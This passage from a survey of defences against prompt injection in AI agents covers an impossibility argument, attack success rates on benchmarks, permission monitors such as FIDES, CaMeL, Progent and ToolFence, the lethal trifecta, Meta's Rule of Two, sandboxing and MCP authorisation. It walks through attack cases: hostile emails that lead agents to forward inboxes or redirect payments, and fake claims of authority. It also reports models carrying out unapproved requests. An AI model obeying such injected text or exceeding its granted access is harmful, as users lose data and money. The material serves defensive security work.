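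Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even a perfect boundary would not be enough. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The danger is that this factual claim may be false, but an agent that ignored all such claims would also ignore the true ones. They draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, its recipient, its subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared. An attacker can misrepresent any of these.

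From this they derive an impossibility argument. Two situations can look identical to the agent even after it has made every check available to it. In one, the department head approved the refund, and in the other, an attacker invented the approval. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it must pay with the same probability $q$ in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability $q$ and blocks the legitimate refund with probability $1-q$, and no training can lower both probabilities.

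The proof doesn't establish that such pairs of situations always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, for instance by checking the company's records or asking the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that defences are not futile. The argument also applies to defences other than training, since separate software enforcing a rule would have to pay or refuse on the same evidence.

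Their experiments suggest that some existing defences focus too narrowly on familiar attack patterns. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In one email of each pair, that clause claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two of Meta's injection classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the paired emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. When the user had asked only for a summary, an open Llama model wrongly replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2%. This result covers one training method on one model, and neither the original model nor SecAlign sent anything in response to 4,300 injections that people wrote for an earlier contest.

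Other results in the same paper are more favourable to training. In one test, a colleague's email combined a permitted request with one the user had not approved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unapproved request in 6% of cases, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user said explicitly that messages to outsiders needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made this mistake. Models differ in this kind of judgement, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend training models on it, together with software that checks claims against the facts.

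### What a low failure rate is worth

Training models to resist injected instructions can be worthwhile even if some attacks still succeed. Companies use spam filters and employ human staff knowing that both sometimes fail. An attack that works one time in 500 takes more attempts to exploit than one that works every other time, and repeated attempts are easier to notice. Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests are harsher than real conditions, since real attackers can seldom practise on the exact system they are targeting or make so many attempts.

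The protection offered by a low attack success rate depends on the number of targets and on what the agent can do. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. If one hostile message reached a million assistants and worked at that rate, about 2,000 of them would follow its instructions. That might be tolerable for assistants that only summarise newsletters, but hardly for ones that pay invoices. The rate can also rise once attackers adapt. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raised success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from under 1% to 96.7% by letting an automated attacker revise its emails. In 2025, Anthropic described a 1% attack success rate as a "meaningful risk".

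The analogy with human staff is weaker here because copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, whereas a lie that fools one employee may not fool the next. The Decoder, a technology news site, called OpenAI's comparison with social engineering misleading.

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees difficult. The company said it aims to find attacks before outsiders do and to keep making them harder to exploit. In March 2026 it reported that most of the attacks it knew of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. These attacks typically try to extract private information from a conversation. For the rest, OpenAI advised designers to assume that some manipulation will succeed and to limit the damage, much as an employer caps the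 refunds that one worker can give.

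## The case for enforcing permissions outside the model

Some researchers want AI agents to have limits that hold even when the model has been deceived, just as a till can enforce an employer's cap on refunds even when a customer has fooled the worker. In their view, a mail assistant that forwards the inbox to a stranger has failed at authorisation, because the harness carried out an action that no authorised person had ordered. They consider it less important whether the model recognised the stranger's email as an attack. They want a deterministic check, which is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same inputs, to decide which tool calls go ahead.

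Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection in agents "an authorization problem, not a content problem". Outside content can still legitimately influence what an agent does. In an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent can't know the file's identifier in advance and has to get it from the search result, but that result might also contain an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The identifier helps complete the task the user authorised, whereas the instruction would add a new one. The paper's system, SARA, lets content suggest an action but runs the call only if the user's request and the earlier authorised steps support it.

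Tool calls are a convenient place to check permissions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them. Code can also compare a call's name and arguments with a rule far more reliably than it can interpret a paragraph of English.

### Older ideas behind the check

The basic component is a reference monitor, which checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. James Anderson described it in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and set three requirements: every access must go through the monitor, the monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to verify. In an agent, the monitor sits between the model's tool call and the software that executes the call. A monitor that checked a coding agent's shell commands but not its MCP tool calls would fail the first requirement.

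Kenneth Biba's 1977 integrity model gives each program and each piece of data an integrity level, which reflects how trustworthy it is. In the version that fits agents best, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level, and no program may change anything above its own level. Willison and Bista's rule is much the same. Under it, a mail assistant that had read a stranger's message could no longer write to the user's calendar.

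Information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalised in 1976, attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as programs copy and combine it. A label can record where the data came from or who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both, because a reader needs permission for every source. If the labels instead record who could have written each document, any of the four may have influenced the summary, because changing one source can be enough to change it.

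### Two checks on every call

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turn these ideas into two policies for agents. In a simplified notation, let $X(a)$ be everything that may have influenced an action $a$, including the choice of tool and its arguments. Let $I(x)$ be the integrity of an input $x$, with 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, and let $Q(a)$ be the integrity that the action requires. The first check allows the action only if

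$$\min_{x\in X(a)} I(x)\;\ge\; Q(a).$$

One untrusted input is enough to block an action that requires trusted ones. The second check concerns confidentiality. Let $D(a)$ be the data that the action sends, $S(x)$ the people who may read an item $x$, and $R(a)$ the recipients. The check allows the action only if

$$R(a)\;\subseteq\;\bigcap_{x\in D(a)} S(x),$$

which means that every recipient must be entitled to read every item that went into the message.

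For the request to summarise today's mail and book a budget meeting with Priya, the labels could look like this:

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's request | 1 | Anyone |
| Priya's address, from the contacts | 1 | The user and Priya |
| The user's free hours, from the calendar | 1 | The user, Priya and other colleagues |
| A message from the finance team | 0 | The user and the finance team |
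| A stranger's email | 0 | The user and the stranger |

The finance team's message has integrity 0 because its body may quote outsiders. Booking a meeting and sending mail both require integrity 1.

Suppose the assistant proposes an event with Priya, using only the first three items. The lowest integrity among them is 1, so the call passes the first check. Only the user and Priya may read all three, and the invitation goes to Priya, so the call also passes the second check and the monitor allows it.

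Now suppose the stranger's email leads the assistant to propose forwarding the finance team's message to the stranger. The lowest integrity among the inputs is 0, below the required 1, and the stranger is not a permitted reader of the message. Either failure would be enough for the monitor to refuse.

The checks often catch different things. If a hostile email made the assistant delete next week's appointments, only the first check would stop it, since deleting an appointment sends nothing to anyone. If the assistant, with no attacker involved, looked up the wrong Priya and sent her confidential figures from the user's own files, every input might be trusted, and only the second check would stop the call.

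Developers can combine the checks in several ways. Costa and colleagues note that the second alone does not prevent injection but limits what a successful attack can leak. With the first alone, the monitor treats any disclosure chosen on trusted inputs as intentional, so a user could deliberately send a confidential message to a new lawyer. Requiring both is strictest. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a looser rule for FORGE, their reference monitor:

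$$\text{Deny}(a)\;\Leftarrow\;\text{External}(a)\wedge\text{Tainted}(a)\wedge\text{Secret}(a)$$

FORGE then refuses a message only if it goes to an outsider, was influenced by untrusted text, and carries sensitive data. The assistant could therefore answer a stranger's question about office hours, which the strict integrity check would forbid.

The first check has a serious problem when applied to an ordinary agent. The day's mail is already in the context when the model books the meeting, and a cautious monitor has to count the whole context as an input to the call, so it refuses a harmless meeting along with the attack. Several newer designs are meant to solve this problem.

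### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, solves it by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. As Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) explain in *ToolFence*, it uses one model to plan, another to process untrusted data, and a custom interpreter to run the plan. For the mail assistant, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but no mail. It writes a short program for the whole task.
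2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches today's messages and stores them in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. To produce the summary, the program calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the messages but has no tools. Its answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the restrictions on every message that went into it.
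5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the records for the arguments with a policy, and runs the call only if the policy permits it.

The program might look like this:

```python
messages = search_mail(received="today")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", messages)
priya = find_contact("Priya")
slot = first_free_hour(read_calendar("this week"))
create_event("Budget meeting", slot, [priya.address])
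show_user(summary)
```

A stranger's email could still make the quarantined model write a false summary, but it could not make the assistant forward the inbox, because the program has no line that sends mail and the quarantined model cannot add one. The assistant adds the meeting to the calendar in the same session. The untrusted mail does not influence that entry, because the title, time and guest come from the request, the calendar and the contacts.

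This works less well when the mail should influence the entry. If Priya writes that she is only free on Tuesday afternoon, the program could have the quarantined model extract that time from her message, but the time would count as untrusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL then asks the user to endorse the action. A request to follow whatever instructions the messages contain is harder still, because the planning model cannot write the program without knowing those instructions.

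Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, handles more of these cases by keeping the ordinary loop, in which the planner chooses each call after seeing the last result. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with the label of the planner's context. If the data would make the context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to another tool, for example to send the text of three emails to a colleague without reading them.

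The policy can also set different requirements for different parts of a call. FIDES can require that only trusted inputs determine whether to send a message and who receives it, while allowing untrusted text in the body.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on the hidden data. FIDES lets it query an isolated model whose answer must have a fixed form, such as yes or no. For example, when the planner checks whether any email requests a meeting, it receives only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. The answer's label records its form as well as its source, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted free text.

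A single yes or no is very unlikely to carry an instruction to forward the inbox, but it still gives the sender some influence. A stranger who writes to request a meeting can change the answer from no to yes and supply the details of the event. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the user meant by their request to the agent, so it can't be decided from the label.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces CaMeL and FIDES to the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Both systems keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

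*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a screener to mark which parts of the agent's history are needed at each step. The screener can be a second language model, or a small neural network that uses measurements of how strongly a model's output depends on each part of its input. RTBAS combines the labels of the marked parts, then hides from the main model everything with a label more restrictive than the combined one. If the main model's next tool call would violate the policy under the combined label, RTBAS asks the user whether to allow it.

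The security of RTBAS doesn't depend on the screener's judgement. RTBAS hides anything the screener doesn't mark as relevant, so a screening mistake should not let untrusted text influence a call unnoticed. If the screener wrongly marks a stranger's email as relevant to the booking, the combined label becomes untrusted and the user gets an unnecessary question. If it wrongly leaves out Priya's message, the model doesn't see it and may choose a bad time.

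### Rules about tools and arguments

Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, uses a list of rules instead of labels on data. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid take precedence over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A policy for the budget meeting could allow searches for today's mail, the contact and calendar lookups, and a new event whose only guest is Priya's address. It would have no rule for sending mail, so Progent would block any attempt to forward a message.

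Few people want to write such a list for every request, so Progent has a language model write the first version of the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent reads any untrusted content. The policy often needs to change during the task. If a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it opens the email. The model that writes the policy may then propose an update after reading text an attacker could have written.

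Progent therefore checks each update with a solver, a program that can establish whether a logical statement holds for all possible values. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that a policy $P$ allows, the solver tests whether

$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

for the proposed policy $P'$. If it holds, the update can only remove permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the update would allow at least one new call and needs approval. A hostile email may fool the policy model into proposing permission to send mail, but Progent will not add that permission silently. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

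FORGE can enforce rules about an agent's history as well as about single calls. An operator could require that a coding agent run a security scan before publishing code, or that an approval appear in the history before a protected call. FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and links each one to everything that may have influenced it. When a language model produces a message, FORGE treats the whole history the model received as a possible influence. The rules are written in Datalog, a database query language that can follow these links through any number of steps.

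Rules based only on a tool's name don't stop attacks that change the tool's inputs. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The agent has to read the bill and make a payment, so both tools must be permitted. A hostile message from elsewhere could lead the agent to send the $100 to a different account, and a list of permitted tools would not block the payment. Adding the stranger to the guest list of the budget meeting is the same kind of attack.

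Progent can restrict the recipient if the user's request states it, but here the agent has to find out who it is. Li and colleagues designed ToolFence for this problem, which they call within-tool hijacking. Before the task begins, a language model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool definitions writes a permission for each expected call. Some arguments must match a value in the user's request or a trusted record, some must come from a named field in the output of a named tool, and the agent can choose the rest. The permission also limits how many times the agent can use it and at what stage of the task.

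For the payment, ToolFence would allow only one payment, and would require the amount to match the request and the recipient to come from the specified bill. It would block a payment to an account number from another message, even if the agent presented the number convincingly, and it would block a second payment to the correct account. When the agent needs a call that the original permissions omitted, a separate language model reviews the proposed call. If that model approves, ordinary code still checks the exact arguments before the call runs.

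Li and colleagues tested how much ToolFence's argument checks matter by removing them and leaving the rest of the system running. On a set of mixed attacks against an agent using the open model Llama 3.3, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Controlling which tools the agent used therefore left a substantial gap when the arguments went unchecked.

### The designers' results

Most of the designers tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It pairs these tasks with attacks planted in the content that the agent's tools return. The table gives the designers' own figures for attack success on AgentDojo and two other tests. Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent, and AgentLAB spreads each attack over many steps.

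| System | Test and setting | Without the system | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 152 successful attacks | 0 |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, with reminders of the user's request | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3% | 29.4% |

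Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers found no successful attacks within their threat model on AgentDojo, and Li and colleagues also recorded none when they ran CaMeL for comparison. RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy, and SARA kept attack success at or below 0.63% in its four main settings. These figures can't rank the systems, because the researchers used different models and attacks, and so started from different attack success rates. Still, quite different designs all produced large reductions.

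The zero for FIDES is the count after manual review. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real injection. They excluded cases in which the monitor had blocked the action, the policy permitted it, or the attack altered only some text. They had also labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a reasonable way to test whether enforcement works once the labels are right, but a company deploying an agent doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear.

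The same experiment shows that FIDES's security comes from its policy. With the policy switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could choose to read the hidden variables. No attacks succeeded once the policy was on, even against an ordinary planner that hid nothing. The variables and constrained questions are there to let the agent complete more tasks under the policy.

Progent's 1.0% attack success rate comes from a setting that automatically approved every expansion of the policy, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user. The guarantee against silent expansion did little in that test, and the figure mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Attack success was 2.5% when the researchers froze the first policy, and zero when a person reviewed that policy and every expansion. The remaining failures on ASB mostly involved hostile tools with names and descriptions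 very similar to those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think even people would find them hard to tell apart.

Palumbo and colleagues also ran a small test comparing enforcement with instructions to the model. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini, with a prompt telling it not to leak data, sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials. With FORGE enforcing any of three policy settings, the agent sent them in none of five trials. In a drug-safety system, agents with only instructions made 40 unauthorised requests for data from the US drug regulator over 15 trials, and FORGE prevented all such requests. These are few trials on particular models, and a newer model might follow the instructions better. FORGE's protection doesn't depend on how well the model follows instructions, provided the policy is right.

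Enforcement also helps models that already resist injection. In AgentDojo, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without added defences and 0.5% of the time with Progent. Most of these results come from attacks fixed in advance, so they do not show what an attacker who studied the monitor could achieve. The strictest policies also prevent some legitimate tasks and require extra computation.

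### Who writes the labels and the policy

A monitor can enforce a correct policy on correctly labelled data without understanding either. But people or other software must write the policy and label the data, and much of the difficulty of the original problem remains in those tasks.

Some labels are easy to assign. Mail servers can often authenticate a sender's address, so a developer could label the address as trusted and the body of the message as untrusted. Other labels require knowledge of how tools interact. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that sends private messages and another that lists sent messages and labels them public. If the agent sends a private message to its own user and then reads it back, the private information is now labelled public. They regard labelling as an open problem that will probably burden developers.

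Forgetting to label text can be dangerous, because RTBAS treats unlabelled text as trusted and public, and Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES also treats it as trusted. Text that the user pastes in is another risk, because these systems generally treat it as trusted too. In one RTBAS test case, the system did not track a possible injection in text labelled as the user's. A test of ToolFence showed a similar weakness. Its full set of checks wrongly accepted five of 285 unauthorised proposals, all from one task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's.

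FORGE will permit a harmful action if the policy permits it, and Palumbo and colleagues exclude that case from their guarantee. Operators can have a language model translate written requirements into Datalog, but the model may drop a condition or invent one. The researchers recommend checking that each requirement has a rule and that each rule has a basis in the requirements. This check is practical for a company's refund policy, which changes rarely and covers thousands of conversations, but much less practical for a personal assistant that receives a new request every few minutes.

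Systems that write a policy for each request, such as Progent, ToolFence and SARA, again rely on a language model to decide what a task requires, although ordinary code performs some or all of the final checks. Narisetty and colleagues observe that a policy written by a model makes it harder to meet the requirement that people be able to verify a reference monitor. The risk is smaller than with an unprotected agent because the model can write the first policy without seeing hostile text, but it can still misunderstand the user. Permissions added later are riskier. Li and colleagues attribute some of ToolFence's failures on AgentLAB to attacks that made a harmful action look like a necessary step, which led the reviewing model to grant permissions that were too broad.

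If a user makes a vague request such as "deal with my mail", a narrow policy will block much of what the user wants, while a broad one will allow much of what a stranger might want. SARA's designers exclude the extreme case, in which a user tells the agent to carry out whatever instructions it finds, because the user has let whoever wrote those instructions decide what the agent does. Even when a request is precise, a monitor may lack facts it needs, such as whether a travel refund was approved.

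A correct check on tool calls also cannot prevent harm that requires no forbidden call. Shi and colleagues exclude from their scope attacks that persuade an agent to prefer one permitted product over another, and attacks that affect only what the agent writes. CaMeL's designers also exclude misleading text. A stranger's email could therefore make the mail assistant tell its user that the budget meeting has been cancelled, and a monitor of tool calls would not stop this. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent's observable behaviour can leak some private information even when the monitor blocks every direct transfer.

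## The case for narrowing what an agent can reach

Many security engineers assume that attackers will sometimes mislead an agent whatever its developers do, so they restrict its access to limit the damage. A mail assistant with no tool for sending mail, and no credential that permits it, can't email the inbox to a stranger, however persuasive the stranger's message is. The limit works even if nobody recognises the attack or labels the message as untrusted. Unlike a reference monitor, which checks each call when the agent makes it, this approach removes abilities before the agent starts work.

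The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same injection could do little in a tightly sandboxed agent with few tools, but could leak data or alter systems if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containing the risk ahead of gains in efficiency.

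### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The theft requires all three, because hostile text has to reach the model, the model has to be able to open the private data, and the data needs a way out.

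A single tool can supply the whole combination. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file. It could also read private repositories and create pull requests that exposed their contents. Email tools are similar, since anyone can write to an inbox. A user can also assemble the combination gradually, connecting a calendar one month and a web search tool the next, without any single connection looking dangerous.

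Willison says that vendors have promptly fixed most of the leaks that researchers reported in their products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources, which MCP encourages. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". He advises these users to avoid the combination entirely.

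Outward communication is the hardest of the three to remove because so many tools provide it. Data can leave in the address of a web request, an automatically loaded image, or a link the user clicks. An assistant that can't send mail may therefore still be able to leak its contents. Some developers stop agents from automatically fetching addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as blocking a common attack, but it doesn't stop a user from clicking a link.

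FORGE's looser rule refuses a message under much the same three conditions, but it tests them on each call, whereas Willison's advice applies to the agent as a whole. His advice requires no labels or record of what influenced what, but it also rules out many harmless tasks.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

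- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent shouldn't run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to supply another reliable check. The count restarts when a new session begins with an empty context.

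Property C is broader than Willison's third ability. Deleting a file or moving money between a user's own accounts changes state without sending data to an outsider, so the Rule of Two covers unwanted actions as well as leaks.

Meta gives an example of each pairing. A travel assistant with A and B searches the web and holds personal details, so it asks for confirmation before booking or paying. A research assistant with A and C can fill in forms on any website, but it runs in a sandboxed browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent with B and C can change a company's production systems, so its developers filter everything it reads according to who wrote it.

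The pairing can also change during a session. An agent could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The text it read online may still mislead it, but it can no longer send out what it finds.

### What the mail assistant could give up

Meta also applies its rule to a hypothetical "Email-Bot", which is very close to the assistant that summarises today's mail and books a budget meeting with Priya. For that request, the choices look like this:

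| What the developer removes | What the user loses | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted content, by showing the assistant only mail from trusted senders | A summary of the whole day's mail, including first messages from new clients | A trusted colleague forwards hostile text, or the assistant misreads the user's request |
| Private data, by disconnecting the inbox, contacts and calendar | The entire task | The assistant misuses whatever public tools remain |
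| Outward communication, by blocking mail and invitations to anyone outside an approved list | Replies and invitations to new people | The assistant deletes appointments, gives a false summary or sends data to the wrong approved person |

An agent that summarizes a user's email needs access to private data, but a developer could limit that access to today's messages, which would protect years of older correspondence. Gmail's permission scopes don't offer that limit, so the developer would have to put a filter between the mail service and the model.

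Restricting outward communication inconveniences the user least, since the assistant can fulfill the request without sending mail. But it must still send an invitation, whose title and description can carry private information to anyone on the guest list. Blocking the mail tool without restricting the guest list would therefore leave a route for exfiltration. Under a strict reading, the Rule of Two still requires approval for the meeting, because creating an event changes state.

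The developer could also split the job between two sessions. The first would read the mail and write the summary, with no tools that change anything. The second would start with an empty context and book the meeting from the user's request, the contacts and the calendar. Priya's message that she is only free on Tuesday afternoon would have no effect on the booking unless the user repeated it. The developer would also have to keep saved notes from passing between the sessions and hide calendar entries written by outsiders from the second session.

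### Harms that remain

The trifecta is a test only for data theft. An agent that can't communicate externally can still delete files, and one with no access to private data can still post spam or submit forms on a stranger's behalf. Removing untrusted content doesn't prevent accidents, such as the weakened login settings that Jones and colleagues described.

Meta's broader definition of C covers deletion, but the company warns that its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in their answers. A user may also approve a harmful action without reading the warning. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

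Least privilege can deal with deletion more directly. A developer could let the mail assistant move messages to the trash but not empty it, or let it create events but not remove them. The agent could still do damage, but the user could usually recover the lost messages.

### Sandboxes, logged-out browsing and vetted tools

A sandbox around a coding agent typically limits it to one project folder and a short list of network addresses. The file limit keeps the agent away from saved passwords, and the network limit restricts where it can send what it reads. The two work best together, because an attacker could still extract the project folder's contents over an open network, and a hostile instruction could destroy files without using the network if file access were open.

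Users often have to switch this protection on. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw's sandbox, which runs tool calls in a separate container for each session, is optional. OpenClaw's developers say the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary" but materially limits access to files and processes. A stricter tool, nono, has the operating system's kernel enforce a list of permitted abilities from the moment the agent starts, and the model can't override that list. nono is meant for agents on a developer's own machine rather than remote ones that run for long periods.

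A sandbox on the user's laptop does little to secure the mail assistant, because its most sensitive data is on the mail provider's servers. Once the network rules let the assistant reach those servers, its credentials determine what it can do there.

Logged-out browsing deals with this by giving the agent no credentials, so it visits websites anonymously. This works for comparing prices or reading the news, but not for paying a bill. It also doesn't protect private details the user typed into the request.

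Some developers also steer users towards directories of vetted tools. The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing any other tool in a sandbox before giving it access to real data. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend approving particular versions as well as particular tools, since an update can make a safe tool unsafe. They also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often. Vetting can keep out malicious connectors, but a user can still create the lethal trifecta by combining three legitimate ones.

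### Credentials and separate identities

A thief can use a stolen access token until it stops working, so ASD's ACSC and its partners advise replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete. Each credential should cover only the resources, operations and period that the job needs, and any extra rights granted for part of a job should end with that part. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for especially powerful actions only at the moment of use. In September, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), finalised more general guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

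The agencies also want each agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register. Services would refuse any unregistered agent. If an assistant borrows its user's login, the mail provider can't tell which of them sent a message, and an administrator may be unable to cut off the assistant without locking out the user. Separate identities solve both problems, and they let a company give the assistant fewer rights than its user.

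In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. A separate identity for the agent wouldn't have prevented this by itself, since the organisation had given that identity too many privileges.

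Companies have begun to sell controls of this kind. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an Nvidia platform that combines software controls on running agents with optional hardware monitoring. But older login standards may need adapting. The Frontier Model Forum notes that their designers assumed predictable software acting for one known person or machine, while an agent improvises and may hand work to other agents.

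### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the rules in the July 2026 version. They build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. For an MCP server that handles the user's calendar, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The agent's software sends a request without an access token.
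2. The MCP server rejects it and returns information about where to get a token, ideally with the scopes that the request needs.
3. The software opens a browser, where the user signs in and approves those scopes.
4. An authorisation server issues an access token for that particular MCP server.
5. The software attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

An MCP server must reject tokens issued for other servers and must not pass them on. A malicious calendar server therefore couldn't use the token it received to open the user's mail through another server that follows these rules.

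The rules encourage least privilege at the start. The software should request only the scopes it needs, and ask for more when a server rejects a call for lack of permission. In this "step-up" process, the new request combines the old scopes with the missing ones:

$$S_{\text{new}} = S_{\text{old}} \cup S_{\text{missing}}$$

This prevents an agent from losing access to one function when it gains another, but it also means that permissions accumulate. Suppose one server handles both mail and calendar, and an assistant asks to read mail on Monday, create events on Tuesday and send a reply on Wednesday. On Thursday it could do all three, even if the user wanted only a summary. The step-up process has no way to remove permissions, so someone has to revoke them separately or let them expire.

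Authorisation is also optional in MCP. The scheme doesn't cover servers that run as programs on the user's machine, which take their credentials from their environment. If a remote server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but the server's operator writes it.

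The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol tightened several authorisation rules. An application that connects to many servers is more exposed to "mix-up" attacks, which confuse it about which authorisation server it is dealing with, so the software must now check the issuer's identity whenever a response includes it (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release candidate announcement). It also may not reuse its own client credentials with a different authorisation server (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog). Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, observes that none of these ideas is new and that they are valuable because they make existing trust relationships explicit.

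These checks confirm that the right software holds the right token for the right server. They don't cover why the model made the call, so an invitation prompted by a stranger's email would pass them all.

### Official advice

The Five Eyes guidance sets stricter limits than most products do. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". An inbox with years of correspondence is sensitive, so a literal reading would rule out the mail assistant in many workplaces. But ASD's ACSC and its partners also criticise an email assistant that can write to any inbox and a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, which suggests they would accept narrower versions. They recommend starting with little access, expanding it as evidence accumulates, and withdrawing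 it after failures.

The guidance supports these recommendations with hypothetical scenarios and established security practice. It doesn't measure how much each one reduces harm. Following all of them would also be a lot of work for a small company.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), launched in February, is a programme for developing standards rather than a set of rules. It includes voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research on agent identity and security testing. A related paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026), asked basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys.

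The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has since released a summary of the responses. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments to help set the project's scope. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies now use for AI.) In October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) appeared as the second post in a NIST series on the subject.

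Other US documents cover related problems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which agents exceed their instructions during training or evaluation. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and mitigations, open for comment until 18 December. Companies deploying agents can find plenty of advice, but this work has not yet settled how to identify agents and authorise their actions.

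### Work that needs standing access

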